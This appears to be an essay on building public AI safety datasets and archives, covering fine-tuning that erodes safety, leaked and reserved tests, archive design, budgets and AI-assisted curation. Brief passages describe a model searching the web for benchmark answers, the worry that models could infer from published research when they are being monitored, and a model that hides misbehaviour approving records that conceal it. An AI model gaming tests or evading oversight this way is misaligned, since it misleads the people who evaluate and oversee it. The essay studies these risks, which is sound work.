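Models need repeated safety tests because later training can undo earlier safety work, even when the new data are clean. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to fine-tuning itself and not only to malicious examples. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) advises developers to run the same safety tests after every update, and notes that there is still no reliable way to certify that a model remains safe after fine-tuning.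 A dataset certificate can't show that a model fine-tuned on the data is still safe.

### Leaked tests

Published safety tests will probably leak into later training data. A model with internet access may not even need to have trained on a test's answers, because it can search for them, as K3 did on one benchmark. Maier notes that when Moonshot compared models on a test of financial analysis, it gave zero to competitors' runs in which the model had looked up the answers.

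The best approach is to publish some test questions for research and keep others secret, replacing the secret ones regularly, as CASP does. This depends on steady funding and a trusted organiser. Publishing old questions also lets developers find and remove any copies in their training data.

A harder problem is that published AI safety research may teach a model how people monitor it. Tice and colleagues suggest that detailed discussions of how developers read a model's written reasoning could help a model infer when someone is watching. Developers could filter out these documents, since they are few and fairly distinct, but a model that can search the web could still find them.

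### Faster progress in the wrong direction

Good public data can make models more capable as well as safer. The National Academies recommend public biological datasets partly so that researchers can build more powerful tools. Accurate scientific text or checked proofs would help any developer who used them, including one who spent nothing on safety.

The objection is weak against data made specifically for safety and much stronger against large, general-purpose datasets. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, training on examples of good conduct slightly lowered the model's general test scores, and a list of corrupted files would teach a model very little. For general-purpose datasets, supporters can reply that leading developers already have plenty of text, so a public collection would mostly help those who are behind, but that would also increase the number of organisations that can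 build a powerful model. There is no adequate general reply, and anyone who funds such a dataset should justify it by its scientific or public value, not as a safety measure.

### Would developers use it?

The techniques require little enough compute for developers to adopt them. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the training compute, and Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from half a billion tokens of extra text, a tiny amount by current standards. Researchers already reuse one another's safety datasets, such as WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

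Leading companies might still not use a public resource. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several of them mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but none gave precise details of what it had removed or how well the filter worked. Outsiders can't tell whether these companies' own datasets are better or worse than a public one. Even a loss of two to four points on general tests could deter a company whose customers compare models by such scores.

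A public dataset would still help universities, smaller developers and government testers, who can't build everything themselves. But better data are not enough when a company doesn't want to use them, because no gatekeeper requires it to do so before releasing a model.

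## Which practices would carry over to AI datasets, and which would not?

Permanent identifiers, version histories and dated copies would work for almost any AI dataset, because the people running an archive can introduce them without anyone else's cooperation. Compulsory deposit and expert checking are harder to copy, because the Protein Data Bank (PDB) established them under conditions that most AI data don't meet.

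### Four advantages of the Protein Data Bank

Crystallographers had an agreed format for finished results and physical measurements to check them against. Their field was small at first, and journals could refuse to publish a structure its authors had not deposited.

An agreed format also needs someone with the authority to change it. Young (2026) explains in *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* that the archive expects to run out of four-character accession numbers by 2028. From about 21 July 2027 it will release entries only under 12-character numbers, which don't fit the old file format, so people who still use that format will have to switch. Nobody could order such a change for AI datasets. Hugging Face can redesign its own forms, but it can't control how companies store their private data.

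The table compares four kinds of AI data on these conditions. One kind, human preference judgments, consists of people's choices between two answers from a model. Developers use these choices to train models to give answers that people like.

| | Agreed format | Evidence to check against | Small professional community | Someone who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General web text | No, pages vary too much | Only for some factual claims | No, there are millions of authors | No, authors need nothing from an archive |
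| Preference judgments | Yes, a question, two answers and a choice | Little, because people can reasonably disagree | Partly, since a few companies hire many of the raters | Whoever pays the raters |
| Safety test results | Possible, if testers record the same details | Yes, others can repeat the test if they have the model | Yes, there are few developers and specialist testers | Conferences, funders and customers, in some cases |
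| Incident reports | Partly, some facts fit fixed fields but the story doesn't | Sometimes, if the developer shares its logs | No, anyone may witness a failure | Mainly regulators and large customers |

Web text does poorly on all of these criteria. An archive could not get millions of authors to answer questions about their pages, but it could still keep dated lists of the pages in a dataset and post a public notice for each withdrawal. Such a notice would have warned people using copies of MS-Celeb-1M that the dataset had been withdrawn.

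A preference judgment is easy to record, but it may have no right answer. If 70 of 100 people prefer answer A, the other 30 haven't made a mistake, and a curator who "corrected" their choices would be deleting real disagreement. An archive should therefore keep each person's choice, along with the instructions people received and some information about who they were. Curators could still look for careless work, such as a rater who always picks the first answer.

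Safety test results are the closest match to protein structures, but a score means little unless people know how the testers graded the answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The testing organisation Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 32.3% on a set of 70 advanced physics problems. Ansari's team gave the model 56 of the same problems and graded it against their own answers, because they could not get the official ones. It scored 82.6% before they changed any questions, and they attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Comparing the safety of two models using scores from different graders could lead to an equally large mistake.

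### Who could refuse what?

AI developers don't need a journal's permission to release their models, but whoever supplies the things they do need could ask them to deposit their datasets first.

| Gate | Who could refuse what | Who would be affected | Current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference rules | Organisers could reject a paper whose data or test results have no accession number | University researchers, and companies that want to publish | Journals already do this for protein structures |
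| Public grants | A funder could withhold money from researchers who don't deposit | Universities and non-profits | An existing practice for protein structures, and a proposal for AI data |
| Computing allocations | The operator of a public supercomputer could refuse time to a project with undocumented data | Groups that can't afford their own computers | A possible extension of American proposals |
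| Procurement | A government department could refuse to buy a model without deposited safety results | Companies that sell to governments | A proposal |
| Licensing | A regulator could refuse permission to release a model | Every developer under its authority | The EU's AI Act relies on penalties, not advance licences |

*National AI Ambitions Need a Data Governance Backbone* (Campo and Marcum, 2025) proposes that organisations developing AI adopt the Research Data Framework, a voluntary guide from the American standards agency NIST that covers data from planning to disposal. Agencies could introduce it through guidance, funding conditions and training, without a new law. Campo and Marcum also expect it to help people trace and share data responsibly in the National AI Research Resource, a shared American computing programme. But because the framework is voluntary, an agency would still have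 to decide which documents to require for a grant or computer time, and then check that applicants had supplied them.

Leading companies can train models without public grants or public computers, so conditions on government purchases would probably influence them more than conditions on funding. A department could ask for the accession number of the safety test results for the exact version it is buying. A company that didn't want the contract could ignore the request, and only a law could compel it to deposit the results. Even the AI Act requires only a summary of training data, which is much less than a deposit.

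### Physicists try to build an archive

Some physicists are planning a shared archive of measurements from ARPES, a technique for studying materials with light. The archive would have neither the PDB's neat format nor its support from journals. Shen and colleagues set out the plan in October 2026, after a workshop at Stanford University in August.

An ARPES measurement is hard to interpret without details of the light, the instrument and the sample, so the plan would have the archive keep original data as well as processed versions, as far as storage allows. Depositors would have to fill in only a small core of metadata, enough to reconstruct the geometry of the experiment. They could put everything else in optional fields and free text, and enter "unknown" or "estimated" for old data.

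The plan is modest because earlier attempts failed. A speaker at the workshop blamed this partly on trying to record everything from the start, and partly on giving depositors no lasting reason to contribute. A standard format for ARPES data and a public platform that accepts it already exist, but few groups have adopted them. The new archive would convert laboratories' files itself, so nobody would have to change their software before depositing.

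Depositors could make data public, restrict access, or let others train a model on the data without passing the data on. One project already offers this last option and had assembled measurements of 102 compounds by August. It plans to publicly release its trained model and a description of each measurement, even where contributors keep the measurements private. AI companies might accept similar terms for sensitive safety records, but outsiders can't check training-only data for errors.

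Volunteers are setting up pilot databases, starting with published data because nobody can be scooped on it. The pilots are meant to show how much storage the archive needs, how much work depositing takes, and whether outsiders can find and reuse the data. The physicists have not settled who will host or pay for a permanent archive, whether companies may train on it, or how to credit people when a model learns from the whole collection.

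They also disagree about whether journals should encourage or require deposits. At the workshop, a proposal to ask major journals to do so got five votes and drew objections, while worries about keeping the archive running got 24. Only 48 people voted, and they had chosen to attend, so the figures are a poor guide to what other physicists want. So far the plan shows that specialists can agree on a starting point, but not whether they will deposit data when no journal requires it.

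### Commissioned data and shared control

A funder can also pay someone to produce the data it wants. The British government gave £8 million to OpenBind, a project that produces data on proteins bound to drug-like molecules. Such complexes are scarce in the PDB, and Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone* quotes Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University as saying that nothing equivalent to the PDB yet exists for them. OpenBind's first release, in May 2026, contained X-ray structures of 699 compounds bound to a single viral protein, with binding strengths for 601 of them, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026).

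In August, OpenBind released 717 structures involving other proteins. Colbert (2026) reports in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* that prediction programs did badly on these structures, especially those of an enzyme that dengue and Zika viruses use to copy themselves. For that enzyme, fewer than 10% of cases had a successful prediction among the top 25. OpenBind's own model scored 92.2% on the viral protein from the May release. New data on unfamiliar targets can therefore expose a weakness that an average score would hide.

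OpenBind is far from its goal. Diamond Light Source's *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium* gives a target of more than 500,000 structures in five years, while Labmate Online's *OpenBind releases first open AI-ready dataset to accelerate drug discovery* reports 800 measurements in seven months. At that pace, 500,000 would take about 365 years. The first months of a project are bound to be slow, but OpenBind's structural data also built on an earlier consortium's research, according to Rosetta Commons' *OpenBind releases initial structure and affinity dataset for structure-based machine learning* (2026). OpenBind will probably need more money as well, since the government's £8 million would come to only £16 per structure.

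A funder that commissions data can enforce delivery by withholding payment until usable data arrive. Commissioning would suit safety tests that companies have little reason to run on their competitors' models. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the AI company. One recipient, CTD Commons, will try to acquire and publish the regulatory files of failed drug programmes, which companies usually keep private. A funder could pay for detailed accounts of AI failures in the same way, though the OpenAI Foundation would have a conflict of interest as the main funder of an archive that included OpenAI's failures.

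Paying for data doesn't settle who should control them. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, propose managing training datasets as commons, meaning shared resources that a community looks after under agreed rules. Their paper, published by the think tank Open Future, sets out six principles:

- share as much as possible, with the restrictions that are necessary;
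- document the data and where they came from;
- respect the choices of the people who created the data or appear in them;
- protect the commons, including by returning some of the value to it;
- maintain the quality of the data;
- set up trusted institutions and involve the community.

Tarkowski and Warso suggest that governments could introduce these principles through regulation, funding or procurement. The principles go beyond FAIR by covering fair pay and participation in decisions. This matters most for preference judgments, because raters' opinions shape a model but raters usually have no say in how developers use those opinions.

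A commons of AI datasets would need working controls as well as good principles, including the same paid staff and checks on outgoing files as any other archive. Tarkowski and Warso gave UK Biobank as an example of restricted sharing of personal data, but two years later someone offered its participants' records for sale.

### A design for a public AI safety archive

Safety test results and incident reports seem the best candidates for a new archive. Most test results can be checked by repeating the tests, and both kinds of record could help people other than the developer find problems. One possible design, described below, bases its minimum record on the small compulsory core in the ARPES plan.

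| Every record | Test results also need | Incident reports also need |
|---|---|---|
| Accession number and version | Name and version of the test | What happened, and when |
| Who submitted it, and who paid them | Instructions, tools and settings | What the AI system could access |
| Exact model version | Number of runs and the result of each | Which safeguards were switched on |
| Usage rights and access tier | Grading method and reference answers | Evidence, such as logs |
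| Links to related records | The model's full output | The developer's response |

Submitters could enter "unknown" in any column except the first, so that a user who saw a dangerous failure could report it even without knowing which safeguards were on.

**Checks.** Software would reject incomplete records, and staff would repeat a random sample of tests on models that are still available. For incidents, a curator would ask both the reporter and the developer for evidence. Each record would carry a label such as "reported", "supported by logs" or "reproduced", so that readers don't mistake an accusation for a finding. Links between records would show when several reports describe the same event. Curators could store these links as FOXDEN does. This data system for a Cornell University X-ray laboratory keeps provenance in separate records and allows a dataset to have more than one parent (Kuznetsov,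 Sun and colleagues, *FOXDEN*, 2026). If an incident report proved false, curators could follow the links to every summary and training file that used it.

**Corrections.** Submitters could revise their own records, and each revision would create a new version without deleting the old one. A developer would have 30 days to reply to a report about its model but could not remove the report. The reply would appear beside it. If the two sides disagreed, curators could add a warning while a panel with no ties to either decided what to do. As in Murthy's case, a decision can take years, so the warning shouldn't have to wait for it.

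**Access.** Most records would be open to everyone. Instructions that would help someone repeat an attack would go into a restricted tier, where approved researchers could study them on the archive's computers. The archive could also delay publishing details for 90 days while a developer fixed the fault. A basic description of every record would be public from the start. FOXDEN is similar in that researchers can publish the metadata while the data stay at the laboratory, and can decide who gets access. A safety archive should give that decision to an independent committee, because a developer has a reason to hide its failures.

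**Reserved tests.** The archive would keep perhaps a fifth of its test questions secret and replace them regularly. It should reserve whole families of questions, because a reworded version of a public question is hardly secret. Shen and colleagues recommend the same precaution for ARPES, where test data should come from different materials, samples or instruments, not just different measurements. Secrecy is harder to maintain for AI tests than for protein structures. CASP can publish a protein's sequence and hide only its structure. In a safety test, the question itself often has to stay secret, but a company can keep a copy when testers send it to a model on the company's servers. The archive would need either an enforceable promise from each company to delete the questions or enough money to use each question only once per company.

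**Budget.** The American PDB centre spends about $420 to check and curate a deposit. At that rate, 20,000 records a year would cost

20,000 × $420 = $8.4 million

for intake alone. Preserving the records at the PDB's $10 each would add $200,000 in the first year and $1 million by the fifth, when there would be 100,000 of them. Reserved tests might cost as much as CASP's former grant, about $640,000 a year. The total would then rise from roughly $9.2 million to $10 million, before the cost of a public website.

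The PDB's cost of $420 per record may not apply to an AI archive, because the PDB has decades of experience, specialised software and depositors who mostly supply the same kinds of file. Software could process many test results for much less, while an incident might require days of interviews and legal advice. Suppose, for illustration, that a test result costs $50 and an incident $5,000. Intake would cost $5.95 million for 19,000 results and 1,000 incidents, but $20.8 million for 16,000 results and 4,000 incidents. Because the total could depend so heavily on the mix of records, the archive should begin with a pilot. Handling 500 records would cost $210,000 at the PDB's rate and would give the archive's managers real figures to plan with.

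The archive might also struggle to attract 20,000 records. The PDB received fewer than that in 2023, after half a century of growth and with journals' support.

### Can AI do the curation?

AI models can already find mistakes that specialists have missed. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for an average of about $2.33 each. The team had first marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When the specialists who had supplied those problems checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the model was right each time.

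Ansari and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. From three public sets, they took 152 problems that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, and asked physicists to examine them. The physicists attributed only four of the failures to the model and the other 148 to faulty questions, reference answers or grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6*P*/18, which is equal.

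When a strong model disagrees with a record, a person should look at the record again. This could save a lot of money. If a model checked all 20,000 records for $3 each and curators reviewed only the 10% it flagged, at $420 each, the total cost would be $900,000. The real saving would be smaller, because the flagged records would include the hardest ones.

This evidence has limits. Physicists could settle each dispute by working through the problem, which nobody can do for a preference judgment or an incident without logs. Ansari's team also checked only the problems the model had failed, so they would have missed any wrong reference answer that the model matched. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so agreement between model and specialist wasn't always independent confirmation.

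Shared mistakes become more serious when a model checks the data that will train its successor. Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 records contain errors. The model can recognise 900 of these and catches 95% of them, but it has learned the other 100 mistakes itself and approves them all. The check leaves 45 + 100 = 145 errors. The dataset is much cleaner, but the model shares 69% of the errors that remain. A successor trained on it may learn the same mistakes and approve them in the next round. In a safety archive, a model that had learned to hide misbehaviour might also approve records that concealed it.

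Using models from several developers would help, although models trained on similar text may share mistakes. Curators should also review a random sample of the records the models approved, and plant known errors to measure how many get through. A sample alone could easily be too small. If 145 of 20,000 records were wrong, a curator who checked 400 at random would expect to find only about three. Each record should list the models that checked it, so that if curators later discover a kind of error that a model misses, they can find and recheck everything it approved.
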